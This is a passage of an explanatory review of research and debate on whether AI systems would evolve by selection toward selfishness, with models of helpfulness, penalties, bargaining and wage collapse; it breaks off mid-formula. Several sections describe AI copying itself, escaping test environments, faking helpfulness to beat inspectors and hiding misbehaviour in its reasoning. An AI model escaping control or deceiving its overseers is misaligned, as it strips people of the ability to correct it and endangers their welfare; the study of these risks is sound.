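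In nature, animals often help one another, and Hendrycks considered whether the same mechanisms might protect people. One is kin selection. According to a rule named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, a tendency to help relatives can spread if

r × b > c,

where *c* is what helping costs the helper, *b* is what the relative gains, both counted in offspring, and *r* measures how closely the two are related. For full siblings *r* is one-half, so helping pays if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. Hendrycks states the rule the wrong way round, but his conclusion follows from the correct version. Between people and AI systems *r* is roughly zero, so no gain to people would be large enough. Between two identical copies of an AI system it would be 1, so he expected AI systems to favour their own kind. People, he noted, are far more closely related to cows than to AI systems,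 and would not like to be treated as they treat cows.

Another mechanism is reciprocity, in which one party helps because it expects a favour in return or wants a good reputation. This works only while both parties have something to offer. Hendrycks thought people would have little to offer far more capable AI systems, and noted that people rarely cooperate with ravens. A jury can judge better than a single expert, but adding toddlers to a jury of adults does not improve its judgment, and he likewise did not expect teams that included people to beat teams made up entirely of AI.

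Good behaviour can also arise without kinship or favours. Spaniels are gentle with people mainly because breeders chose gentle dogs to have puppies.

### Breeders and the wild

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich used selective breeding to reply to Hendrycks. They accepted that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions for evolution by selection, but those conditions can be met whether or not anyone chooses which individuals reproduce. Domestic dogs meet them because they vary, they inherit their temperament, and some have more puppies than others. Yet owners often kill dogs that attack people, or at least stop them from breeding. Hendrycks, they argued, showed that AI would evolve by selection in this broad sense, and then drew a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses.

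Boudry and Friederich consider an animal domesticated if people decide which individuals breed. By this standard, house cats are at best partly domesticated, because the great majority choose their own mates. Animals that escape and breed unsupervised have become feral, and AI systems would also become feral if they began copying themselves without human supervision.

The two philosophers took their framework from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith. He thought that a process could be more or less Darwinian in several respects, whereas by Lewontin's list it either is Darwinian or isn't. He treated each respect as a dimension of a "Darwinian space", much as Hutchinson had made each condition in a niche an axis. One dimension is how accurately offspring copy their parents. Another is how far reproduction is left to specialized cells, such as eggs and sperm. A third is whether small changes in an organism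 have small effects on its fitness, and a fourth is how far an individual's success depends on its own features rather than luck.

A population of wild animals comes close to the textbook case on all four. Other populations are marginal in some way. Cells multiply in a growing body, but not because some are fitter than others. Most computer viruses copy themselves without mutating, and empires expand at different rates without clearly reproducing.

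Boudry and Friederich considered AI development very different from textbook natural selection. Engineers make large changes on purpose instead of waiting for small random ones, and companies borrow from their rivals as well as from their own earlier products. Most importantly, people with some foresight decide which systems to release. The table compares AI development with more familiar cases.

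| | Where new variants come from | What they inherit from | What decides which ones multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild animals | Mutation and recombination | Mostly their parents | Survival and mating |
| Dog breeds | Mutation and recombination | Their parents | Breeders |
| Commercial AI models | Design, training and automated search | Earlier models, including rivals' | Developers, customers and regulators |
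| Feral AI | Copying errors or the systems' own changes | Earlier copies and any code they can find | Access to computers and escape from deletion |

Borrowing mixes lineages, but it needn't weaken selection. Bacteria often acquire antibiotic resistance by taking up genes from quite different bacteria, so they don't have to wait for the right mutation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* suggests that an AI system might similarly find ready-made code that helped it copy itself.

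Control over reproduction may also be too narrow a test. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* describes simulations meant to show that populations can evolve by natural selection even if their members never reproduce. An AI system that nobody dares to switch off because a power grid depends on it could outlast its rivals without copying itself.

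### Do competitors get to choose?

Hendrycks had anticipated the point about breeders in an appendix, where he answered that people who choose AI systems under competition are not really free. If a company has to select whatever wins business, it will end up with much the same systems as natural selection would produce, and a company that selects for gentleness will lose to one that doesn't.

Boudry and Friederich replied that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines publicize their safety records because passengers care about them. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, under strict regulation, although critics had expected competition to lower its standards. The two philosophers admitted that AI is harder to regulate. Engineers can list the main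 ways in which a reactor fails, but AI has far too many uses for such a list. Engineers also understand reactors much better than they understand large AI models. However, breeders bred crops for thousands of years without knowing about DNA, though the crops sometimes became poisonous.

Airlines are an encouraging case because the people in danger are the customers. Customers' preferences offer much less protection when the harm falls on someone else. Boudry and Friederich accepted that domestication does not guarantee safety, since breeders have produced fighting dogs and an army could select AI systems for lethality.

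Boudry and Friederich's reply also leaves open whether there would be room for people. Tractors took over most of the work of farm horses, although tractors have no desires and do not reproduce. Obedient AI systems might displace workers in the same way if employers preferred them. Hendrycks would count this as selfish behaviour, but Boudry and Friederich would not, because they call an AI system selfish only if it has its own survival as an unconditional goal, whatever its designers want. Much of their disagreement with him is therefore about whether AI systems would be selfish or obedient, and people could lose out to either kind.

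### How much control is enough?

Soon after Hendrycks's paper came out, the economist Tyler Cowen complained in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* that the paper offered verbal arguments but no formal model, although biology and economics have many such models. He wanted a model that assumes people will copy and recommend AI systems that please them, at least in the early days, and can reward AI systems for results, as employers do with staff. In standard economic models, a worker who doesn't mind risk can be induced to do the best possible job, while one who dislikes risk will shirk somewhat. If AI systems did no useful work at all, people would stop investing in them. The assumption about rewards is the more doubtful of the two, since it requires AI systems that want something an employer can offer.

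A very simple model brings out what the argument turns on. Suppose there are docile AI systems and pushy ones, and that in each generation the pushy ones would make a fraction *s* more copies because they win more business. Before they can, people find and delete a fraction *d* of them. Relative to the docile systems, the pushy ones then multiply by

(1 + s)(1 − d)

in each generation, and they die out if *d* is greater than s/(1 + s). With an advantage of 10 percent, people need to catch just over 9 percent of the pushy systems in each generation. With an advantage of 50 percent, they need to catch more than a third.

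A pushy variant might hide better, so that people catch only 2 percent of its copies. With the 10 percent advantage, it multiplies by 1.1 × 0.98, or 1.078, in each generation. Starting from one copy for every 10,000 docile systems, it matches them in number after about 123 generations. If a generation is a new commercial release every three months, that takes about 31 years, and its developers have many chances to notice. If the systems copy themselves every hour, it takes about five days.

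These numbers are invented. Hendrycks didn't estimate the advantage or the rate of detection. Boudry and Friederich didn't either, so their confidence in breeders is also a matter of judgement. Economists have since built formal models of AI evolution. In Lo and Zhao's model, from *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), if people have set the wrong target, a faster search makes AI systems reach the wrong behaviour sooner.

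### The 2026 exchange on evolvable AI

The evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels addressed this question in *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, published in PNAS in April 2026. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" settings, where people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" settings, where selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. This distinction resembles Boudry and Friederich's between domesticated and feral AI, but Müller and colleagues are much less confident that AI will stay domesticated.

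Some of the evidence about ecosystems comes from artificial ones. In Tierra, a computer simulation, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Over many generations, such programs have produced parasites, and then parasites of those parasites, although nobody selected for them. The programs are far simpler than any modern AI system, so selfish replication doesn't require intelligence. Harming a cleverer creature doesn't require it either. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects.

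Müller and colleagues also objected to the comparison with dogs and cattle. Farmers have selected animals for milk, meat or colour, they argued, while developers select AI systems for intelligence, which makes escape easier. Boudry answered in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that a greater ability to escape does not bring a desire to escape. Boudry's example was chess computers, which programmers have been selecting for playing strength for decades, and which are no harder to control now that they outplay every grandmaster.

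Boudry is right about desire, but chess computers are a poor test because nothing they learn would help them escape. An AI agent that writes software and finds security flaws is learning the skills it would need to do so. It might escape without any wish to be free, for example because a task was easier to finish on someone else's computer. If it left working copies behind, natural selection could start acting on them.

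Müller and colleagues argue that any attempt to contain evolving AI that doesn't fully succeed will favour the variants best at evading it, just as antibiotics kill most bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. The hidden variant in the simple model spreads for this reason. Boudry accepted the point for AI that had already gone feral.

The two sides disagreed more sharply about AI that anyone can download and modify. Müller and colleagues thought that so many people choosing and copying AI systems for their own purposes would look "less like husbandry and more like ecology". A company might select for docility, but a social media platform might then select systems that held people's attention, and criminals might select ones that got past filters. Boudry replied that dogs and crops never had a central breeder either. Thousands of people chose for themselves, and dogs became more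 varied instead of converging on one selfish type. He compared attention-grabbing AI to cigarettes, which are addictive because their makers want sales. This is a convincing account of who is to blame, but it isn't very reassuring, since cigarettes have killed a great many people while remaining under their makers' control.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that improves AI agents, picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the result. Müller and colleagues thought such methods were "edging closer" to an ecosystem. But Boudry considered the program still a breeder's tool, because people had chosen the coding tests that largely decide which agents have successors. His description seems right, though those people did not choose between the agents one by one.

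Szathmáry warned that the world might see a new "major transition" in evolution, in which AI would "replace or at least dominate humans". He and the biologist John Maynard Smith had used that term for changes in what counts as an individual, such as when single cells joined to form many-celled organisms. The older units survived those changes as parts of the new ones, so replacement doesn't fit the idea well. The mitochondria in human cells, for example, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. They are still abundant but can no longer reproduce outside a cell. If a transition involving AI followed this pattern, people would be more likely to become dependent parts of something larger than to disappear.

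Boudry published his criticisms first as essays, including *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), and then as a short commentary in PNAS. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry replied in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeding could go wrong even under human control. Developers have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, and tests can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure. Because society might collapse, Müller and colleagues wanted regulators to act before anyone could be sure of the danger.

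In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responded that breeders had always judged animals by what they could see, and that excessive caution has victims too. He cited opposition to nuclear power, which kept countries burning fossil fuels that polluted the air. The comparison with breeders doesn't quite meet the objection, because misjudging a dog affects one animal, while a company may already have run millions of copies of an AI model it misjudged.

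### What AI systems did in 2026

Both sides could cite recent AI behaviour as evidence. Müller and colleagues cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions and broke into other computers to make unauthorized copies. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay cited an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The reader considered this functional self-preservation and replication.

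Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, offer a useful way to judge such reports. Their question is whether a system can become a lineage, and they look for five properties:

- It can copy itself or start new instances without human help.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- Something produces variation, such as fine-tuning or self-modification.
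- Some variants do better than others under pressures such as rewards, sales or the need to avoid deletion.
- It has access to the outside world through browsers, cloud computers, robots or the like.

The experiments and the break-in are good evidence that AI systems can copy themselves and reach computers they are not supposed to reach, but they don't show selection for escape. Such selection would require generations in which some copies were better at escaping, passed on that ability, and came to outnumber the rest. Müller and colleagues acknowledged that the copying seen so far was "not yet a consequence of evolution", though they thought it opened the way to an ecosystem.

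Boudry argued that today's language models have no goals of their own and would sit idle for ever if nobody gave them tasks. But people do give them tasks, often on a large scale. Lo and Zhao relay OpenAI's account that about 10,000 of its agents worked together in 2026 on a famous problem about fluid flow and proposed a solution in about 88 hours. The agents tried different approaches, shared what they found and built on the promising results. This was selection among ideas for a purpose people had chosen, and it did not depend on which agents would leave more copies.

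He also denied that language models truly deceive anyone. Moths whose markings fool more birds leave more offspring, but a language model's future spread, he wrote, does not depend on how well it deceives. He thought that models produce deceptive text because they have learned from human writing, and that developers who notice this retrain them.

Even under domestication, selection can favour a trait that misleads people. People choose between AI models, and developers train them partly on people's ratings, so a model that tells people what they want to hear may well spread. Hendrycks had predicted this kind of flattery, and Boudry himself has described current AI systems as sycophantic because of what companies and customers select for. But the evidence from 2026 does not show selection for survival or domination against the wishes of the people in charge.

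### AI outside human control

Boudry expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, through accident or malice, and thinks they would be very hard to stamp out. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. But he expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with tame AI systems helping to hunt the feral ones. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely kill all their prey, though he mentions early humans as an exception because they drove several species of large animals to extinction. The comparison with parasites also holds only while feral AI depends on people.

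Müller and colleagues are more pessimistic because people and AI systems draw on some of the same resources. They expect that an efficient self-replicator would eventually divert things people need to live, even without ill will or superhuman intelligence. The two sides differ about how close such AI is and how much damage it would do. But both agree with Hendrycks that AI systems reproducing and competing without human control could evolve to preserve themselves and seize resources, and that this would be dangerous.

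## Would machines' dependence on people protect people?

For now, AI systems still need people to build their chips, power their data centres and repair them after failures. Butler guessed that machines that depended on people would be kind to them. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) built a mathematical model to work out when natural selection would favour such kindness. They found that dependence alone is not enough, because helpful AI spreads only if people treat it better than they treat other AI. Even then, it may not be helpful enough for people to survive.

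The model follows AI instances, which are running copies that each use a fixed amount of computing. In each generation, or cycle of training and release, a self-directed instance puts everything it earns into making more copies, while a helpful instance spends a fraction *c* of its earnings on a service for people, such as public health. A lineage is a family of systems that share weights or training methods. Its instances inherit the same tendency to help, so a lineage can be, say, 40 percent helpful. The model doesn't require any instance to care about people or know that it is competing.

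Suppose helpful AI makes people richer, and they use the money to double the number of data centres for AI of every kind. Helpful and self-directed lineages both double, although only the helpful ones put effort into making people richer. If that effort reduces their growth by 5 percent in each generation, they fall another 5 percent behind the self-directed lineages each time, however rich people become. AI could therefore depend entirely on human prosperity and still evolve to contribute nothing to it, much as fishing crews can wipe out the fish they all depend on.

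### Help as insurance

Helping people can benefit AI systems if people favour the systems that help. Lo and Zhao focus on repairs. Copies of a model share weights, hardware and power supplies, so one fault can stop them all at once. Such a fault occurs in each AI generation with probability *p*, and only the instances that somebody restores continue. People restore a helpful instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. At *s* = 1 they restore only helpful instances, and at *s* = 0.5 they are equally likely to restore any instance, regardless of behaviour.

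Under these conditions, helping works like insurance. A lineage pays a premium in normal generations and collects after a shock. Suppose that people target their repairs perfectly and no lineage can repair itself. If a fraction *f* of a lineage helps, its growth in a normal generation is proportional to 1 − cf, and the number that survive a shock is proportional to *f*. Because growth compounds, the lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth:

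p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − cf)

Setting the derivative to zero gives f = p/c. If each generation has a 2 percent chance of a shock and helping reduces growth by 5 percent, the best helpful share is 0.02/0.05, or 40 percent. The table shows how four lineages fare over 50 generations that include one shock.

| Helpful share | Growth over 49 normal generations, relative to never helping | Fraction that survives the shock | Final relative size |
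|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 40% | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

Lo and Zhao assume that an AI generation lasts three months to a year, so 25 to 120 AI generations fit into a human generation of 25 to 30 years. A 2 percent chance of a shock per AI generation then means one every 12 to 50 years on average. This rate is a guess, because nobody has a record of failures in which every copy would be lost unless somebody restored it.

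### How much help would selection favour?

People make mistakes, and AI systems may learn to repair themselves. Let *h* be a lineage's own capacity to restore its instances, divided by people's capacity to do so. If people offer repairs but no other reward, and *s* is above 0.5, selection favours a helpful share of

p/c − (1 − p) × [(1 − s) + h] / (2s − 1)

with anything below 0 counting as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. The first term is the value of helping as insurance. The rest is protection that a lineage gets without helping, either because people restore self-directed instances by mistake or because the lineage restores its own.

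With the same shock risk and cost as before, the share is 0.40 if people's targeting is perfect and the lineage can't repair itself. It falls to about 0.28 if their targeting is 90 percent accurate, and to about 0.16 if the lineage also has a tenth of people's repair capacity. At 90 percent accuracy, the share reaches zero when *h*, the lineage's repair capacity as a fraction of people's, is about 0.23. With perfect targeting, it reaches zero when *h* is about 0.41. AI could therefore stop helping people well before it could repair itself as well as they can.

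These intermediate shares arise only if the copies in a lineage act independently. If all the copies do the same thing in each generation, the lineage can't hedge by having only some of them help, and selection favours either always helping or never helping. In the running example without self-repair, selection favours always helping only if people's accuracy is at least 92.5 percent, so at 90 percent such a lineage would not help at all. Copies with the same weights may well behave alike, so the formula could be too optimistic.

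It could also be too gloomy, because people do more than repair AI. They pay for it in ordinary times. Let *B* be the reward that people give to an instance they favour, as a fraction of its normal earnings. Selection favours full helpfulness whenever

(2s − 1) × B ≥ c.

This condition resembles Hamilton's rule for helping relatives, except that accurate targeting replaces close kinship. At 90 percent accuracy and a 5 percent cost, a reward of 6.25 percent is enough. The condition doesn't depend on self-repair, so a lineage that no longer needed people's repairs would still help people for the reward. This is probably the paper's most encouraging result, and it resembles how customers already treat AI products more closely than the repair mechanism does. But the reward has to keep pace with what AI earns. If AI became a hundred times more productive and people did not, people might be unable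 to afford even a 6.25 percent reward.

### Why the protection might fade

A lineage can spend its earnings on its own repair systems instead of on people. In the running example, at 90 percent accuracy, each unit of earnings spent on helping people buys 16 units of extra restoration, where one unit of restoration is people's full repair capacity for one instance. Selection favours helping as long as the same spending on self-repair buys fewer than 16 units. Once it buys more, the helpful share drops straight from 28 percent to zero. Better self-repair technology could therefore end AI's helpfulness quite suddenly.

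Growth in the number of AI systems can have a similar effect without any new technology. If a fixed number of human repair crews has to serve twice as many instances, each instance gets half as much attention, and *h* doubles. A lineage that starts with a tenth of people's capacity would stop helping once the AI population reached about 2.3 times its original size. This loss of helpfulness eventually becomes permanent if AI can keep growing without human repairs. Otherwise, shocks keep cutting its numbers, and helpfulness may return. However, many repairs don't have to be divided among instances, since a single software patch can restore every copy that needs it.

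People may also stop checking which systems deserve their help. Checking takes effort, and everybody may benefit from the better AI that results. Lo and Zhao imagine two heritable types of people, those who check and those who support any AI indiscriminately. If both types benefit equally, the checkers' extra effort means they leave fewer descendants and eventually die out. If checkers keep some of the benefit for themselves, they can spread, but only once there are enough of them. In the running example, without self-repair, even perfect checkers have to make up more than 55 percent of the population before selection favours any helpfulness.

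This part of the model seems the least realistic. Taxpayers share the cost of inspecting meat and aircraft, and Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions could change the result. Differences in birth rates would also take many human generations to remove the checkers, and dozens of AI generations would pass in each one. The more immediate danger is that voters or companies will decide within a few years that checking costs too much.

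### Helpful, but not helpful enough

Even if selection favours some helpfulness, people may still die out. Lo and Zhao write the growth rate of the human population, per human generation, as

g + E × [f × b − (1 − f) × d].

Here *g* is how fast people would multiply without AI, and *f* is the helpful share. *E* is people's exposure to AI, which rises with the number of AI instances per person. For each unit of exposure, *b* is the benefit of helpful activity and *d* is the harm from self-directed activity. If exposure can rise without limit, people need *f* to be above d/(b + d). If exposure has a ceiling, *f* can be somewhat lower, because people's natural growth makes up for some of the harm.

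If *g* is 0.10, *b* is 0.20 and *d* is 0.10, the required share is one-third. The table applies these made-up numbers to the running example.

| Targeting accuracy (s) | Self-repair (h) | Helpful share (f) | Effect on human growth per unit of exposure | Exposure at which people start to decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.40 | +0.020 | Never |
| 90% | 0 | 0.28 | −0.017 | 6.0 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.16 | −0.054 | 1.9 |
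| 90% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.100 | 1.0 |

In the third row, AI kills people off even though it keeps doing useful things for them. If AI can multiply faster than people even when they don't repair it, people's exposure to AI keeps rising until the harm outweighs both the help and their natural growth.

This result depends on the assumed harm *d*, and the model doesn't specify what causes it. Self-directed AI might take farmland, use up energy or poison rivers, and each would imply a different value of *d*. If self-directed AI did no harm, people would survive however little it helped them, though they would become a tiny minority. The harm *d* therefore plays much the same part as how much of people's room each machine took up in the Lotka–Volterra example.

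Complete dependence offers people some protection against extinction. Suppose AI cannot repair itself at all, and people can repair less as their numbers fall. When self-directed AI drives the human population down, the next shocks cut AI back more deeply, which reduces the harm and lets people recover. The human population therefore cannot shrink to zero, though this would be a terrible way to live. In a simulation of this case, people declined, the AI population collapsed, and then both grew again.

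When AI has some capacity to repair itself, the outcome can depend on how fast the human population grows relative to the AI population. More people can offer more repairs, which makes helping them more worthwhile. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, with shocks arriving at random. In 52 percent of them, AI became helpful enough to sustain people within ten human generations. In one run, five shocks struck in the first human generation, and these early breakdowns held back the AI population while the human population grew. People went on to flourish. In another run, only one shock struck in that generation, and the human population dwindled towards zero.

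To see how demanding the conditions are, Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 random combinations of shock risk, cost, accuracy and required share. With no rewards and no self-repair, AI was helpful enough in 2.4 percent of them. Adding a reward of 20 percent of normal earnings raised the figure to 36.4 percent. They chose the ranges for illustration and warn against treating the results as probabilities. Still, the jump suggests that rewarding good behaviour in ordinary times matters more than rescuing well-behaved systems after disasters.

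### Punishing AI that doesn't help

People can also restrict systems that don't help, for example by refusing to deploy them or give them computing power. Lo and Zhao treat this as a penalty that removes a fraction of an instance's copies, and they compare four kinds of AI. One remains self-directed, one helps people, one fakes helpfulness while remaining self-directed, and one escapes by copying itself where people have no control. In their example, helping reduces growth by 10 percent, faking by 15 percent and escaping by 20 percent. Inspectors misjudge 10 percent of the self-directed and helpful systems, but they never catch the ones that fake or escape. The table gives each kind's growth relative to that of a self-directed system with no penalty.

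| Penalty | Self-directed | Helpful | Faking | Escaping | Fastest-growing kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Self-directed |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Helpful |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Faking |

Helpful AI grows fastest when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent. Below that range, self-directed AI outgrows it despite being penalised. Above it, mistaken penalties slow helpful AI so much that AI that fakes helpfulness does better. If inspectors made no mistakes, even the harshest penalty would favour real help. With the other assumptions unchanged, no penalty would work if the error rate were above about 27 percent. Nor would any penalty work if faking took less effort than helping.

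Boudry and Friederich's confidence in breeders therefore depends on how well the breeders can judge AI systems, and there is some evidence that this is hard. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which developers penalized AI systems for misbehaviour that showed up in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the systems learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. In practice, inspectors would presumably catch some fakes, which would make heavier penalties safer than they are in the model. The model also leaves out the possibility that more capable systems might anticipate the inspections or influence the inspectors.

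Success can also be temporary. Suppose people breed fully helpful AI, then lose control over which systems get copied and restore helpful and self-directed AI alike. If helping people puts helpful AI at a 5 percent disadvantage, it shrinks by that much relative to self-directed AI in each normal generation. If one human generation spans 25 AI generations, helpful AI ends it at 28 percent of its original relative size. The figure is 8 percent for 50 AI generations and 0.2 percent for 120. This can happen only if self-directed AI exists somewhere, so eliminating every strain of it would matter a great deal.

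The decline is much slower if people still favour helpful systems when they make repairs. In three simulated cases with 50 AI generations per human generation, the helpful share averaged at least 87 percent during the first human generation after control ended. It was falling toward levels between 20 and 48 percent, but typically took 12 to 45 human generations to get close. People could therefore see AI behave well all their lives and wrongly conclude that it always would. The delay is also a reason to be cautious about the model's other forecasts, because most of them assume that AI adjusts to new conditions at once.

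People's control over AI may weaken even if nobody gives it up deliberately, because restraining AI requires skills that don't depend on it. Lo and Zhao suppose that keeping such skills lowers a person's reproduction by 30 percent, but that only people who have them can reproduce when AI fails. In their example, at least 40 percent of people must keep these skills for penalties to favour helpful AI. If there are 50 AI generations per human generation, a 1 percent chance of failure in each AI generation would lead everyone to keep the skills. At a 0.2 percent chance, only about 32 percent would, which is below the 40 percent needed. The assumption about reproduction is extreme, but people do tend to let their skills lapse when a machine rarely breaks down.

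### Partnership and bargaining

Other researchers have modelled people and AI as a mutualism, biologists' term for a relationship that benefits both species. Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, tracks human well-being, AI development, governance and conflict over time. In the model, people and AI each benefit from what the other supplies, while lopsided growth creates conflict and governance reduces it. A coexistence index is high when people, AI and governance all do well and conflict stays low. In simulations, the index reached 0.991 with moderate governance, 0.320 with none and 0.352 with too much.

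Chakraborty also tried 1,225 combinations of starting levels for AI development and governance. People and AI coexisted in 52.5 percent of them, AI dominated in 40.5 percent, and in the other 7 percent the two ended up in a relationship that benefited neither much. AI's starting level mattered most, and high levels led to domination. These percentages depend on the starting levels and other settings, which Chakraborty chose rather than estimated from data.

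This model, like Lo and Zhao's, implies that too much control can backfire. In Chakraborty's simulations, heavy governance keeps AI from developing enough to be useful, while in Lo and Zhao's example heavy penalties favour fakes. But Chakraborty assumes mutual benefit and includes no rival kinds of AI. The model can therefore be used to study what would keep a partnership stable, but not whether AI that cooperated would be outcompeted by AI that didn't.

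Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models people and AI as bargaining over resources, and asks when people would be at least as well off as before AI. In this model, an AI that doesn't care about people gives them resources only to keep itself productive. If it could produce 70 percent of its full output without them, their cooperation adds the other 30 percent, so it will give them at most 30 percent of the resources.

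That might be plenty, because AI also makes resources more useful to people. In Mohseni's formula, if each unit becomes ten times as productive in human hands, people need only a tenth of the total to live as well as before. If a tenth also covers what people need to keep working for AI, trade could preserve their old standard of living until AI could produce 90 percent of its output alone. But that is the most AI could offer without losing from the trade, and a party with nearly all the bargaining power can pay people just enough to keep them working. That may leave them worse off than before AI, even while AI needs them.

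Once AI needs nothing from people, trade gives it no reason to leave them anything. Mitochondria have survived inside other cells because their hosts need them, but Mohseni notes that the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion after acquiring another way to do the same job. People could still protect themselves by threatening to inflict losses on AI, as long as those losses stayed large relative to what it could produce. If they couldn't protect themselves this way, they would have to rely on AI caring about them.

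Such AI would face the competition that Lo and Zhao describe. In Mohseni's model, AI systems grow in proportion to the resources they keep. If caring systems leave 10 percent for people, uncaring ones that leave nothing will spread unless they lose at least 10 percent to sanctions on average. Monitors that catch half of the uncaring systems would have to take at least a fifth of what each caught system owns. When the monitors are AI systems from the same population, enforcement weakens as uncaring systems spread among them, and beyond a certain point it can't recover.

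Mohseni assumes that AI will become steadily more independent, but this might not happen if new tasks for people keep appearing. People also lose nothing if AI can get all it wants without affecting what they have. Neither possibility would protect everyone equally. If several groups can supply the same thing, AI can make them compete until each accepts no more than it would get without a deal. A small group that controls something AI can't get elsewhere, such as a key stage in making chips, could stay prosperous until AI was almost independent. Everyone else would come to depend on the goodwill of AI or of that group much earlier.

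## Could people still earn or own enough to live?

AI that no longer needed people's help might still find it worthwhile to hire them because of comparative advantage, a principle economists usually credit to David Ricardo. Even if one party is better at everything, both can gain from trade if each concentrates on the work for which it gives up the least other output.

Suppose a machine can draft 100 contracts or pack 20 crates in an hour, while a person can draft one contract or pack two crates. In the time it takes to pack a crate, the machine could draft five contracts but the person could draft only half of one, so the person should pack. An hour of the person's packing saves the machine a tenth of an hour, which is enough time to draft ten more contracts. An employer therefore gains by hiring the person at any hourly wage below the cost of renting the machine for a tenth of an hour.

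If machines rent for $50 an hour, the person can earn up to $5. If companies then build so many machines that the rent drops to $1, the most the person can earn is 10 cents, although they still have the same comparative advantage in packing crates. An hour's wage would still buy ten contracts, because contracts would be cheaper too. But people need food and somewhere to live, and if land doesn't get cheaper as fast as machines do, the wage can fall below subsistence, the lowest wage on which a person can stay alive.

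### What happened to working horses

Demand for working horses survived several inventions that might have destroyed it. On the English canals that spread from about 1750, a horse could pull some 50 times as much as it could with a cart, but cheaper transport led people to ship far more goods. Railways destroyed the long-distance coach trade. The number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and freight still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. The United States had more horses per person in 1900 than ever before.

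The internal combustion engine ended the growth in horse numbers. Early tractors could plough but could not work among growing crops, and as late as 1940 most American farms had horses or mules and no tractor. But tractors kept improving, and by 1950 the US horse population was 70 percent below its peak. By 1960 it was 85 percent below. Worldwide there are now about 40 percent fewer horses than in 1890, and in Europe about 90 percent fewer.

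Cheaper food did not save horses. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, and a horse could still plough as much land in a day as before. But a horse also needed a stable, a vet and much of the farmer's time, and tractors probably lowered those costs much less. People would face a similar danger if manufactured goods were cheap but housing was expensive.

In 1966, the economist Wassily Leontief warned that machines could replace human workers as they had replaced horses. US unemployment passed 10 percent in 1982, which seemed to support him, but it has generally been much lower since, and many economists now regard the comparison as discredited. Still, a long record of employment doesn't guarantee future work. In 1900, someone could have cited 150 years of evidence that there would always be work for horses.

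The comparison is weaker as a guide to whether people would survive. Farmers controlled how many horses were bred, while people decide for themselves whether to have children. In 1940, 314,000 horses and mules disappeared from American farms, but federally inspected slaughterhouses killed only about 19,000. Many farmers kept their old animals and didn't replace them. Horses also couldn't vote for a pension, and they owned nothing, so the savings from tractors went to farmers and their customers. Their history shows that a worker's output can become worth less than the worker's upkeep, but not what happens when such workers own land and can vote.

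### Could wages fall below subsistence?

Matthew Barnett argued in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) that human wages could follow the same path. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he meant technology that can replace human workers in every task, including physical work and any jobs that people have yet to invent. He started from a standard formula for an economy's output, *Y*:

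Y = A × L^a × K^b

*L* is the amount of labour, *K* is capital such as factories and railways, and *A* is productivity, or how much the economy produces from a given amount of both. When *a* is below 1, each additional worker adds less than the one before if nothing else changes. Employers in a competitive market pay workers roughly what one more worker would add, so wages fall as *L* grows, and AGI would make *L* grow enormously.

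This could happen quickly if AI multiplied faster than the things workers use. The world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would take a huge amount of planning and many permits. But AI would also help build factories and make discoveries, both of which raise wages, and Barnett thought it plausible that wages would rise for many years after AGI arrived.

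He was more pessimistic about the long run because productivity, like population, can't grow exponentially for ever. Once invention slows, the supply of land and energy limits output, and each new machine pushes wages down.

When all workers are human, wages that fall below subsistence eventually recover, because some workers die and the survivors become scarcer and better paid. But if machines can do the same work, companies will keep adding them until wages only just cover a machine's upkeep. A human body uses about 100 watts. If an AI system could do the same work on 10 watts, a wage that covered its running costs could be too low to keep a person alive. Barnett guessed that human wages had a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence by 2045 and a two-in-three chance by 2125.

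An illustration with made-up numbers shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that output depends on labour, with an exponent of 0.6, and on a fixed amount *R* of some resource such as land, with an exponent of 0.4:

Y = A × R^0.4 × L^0.6

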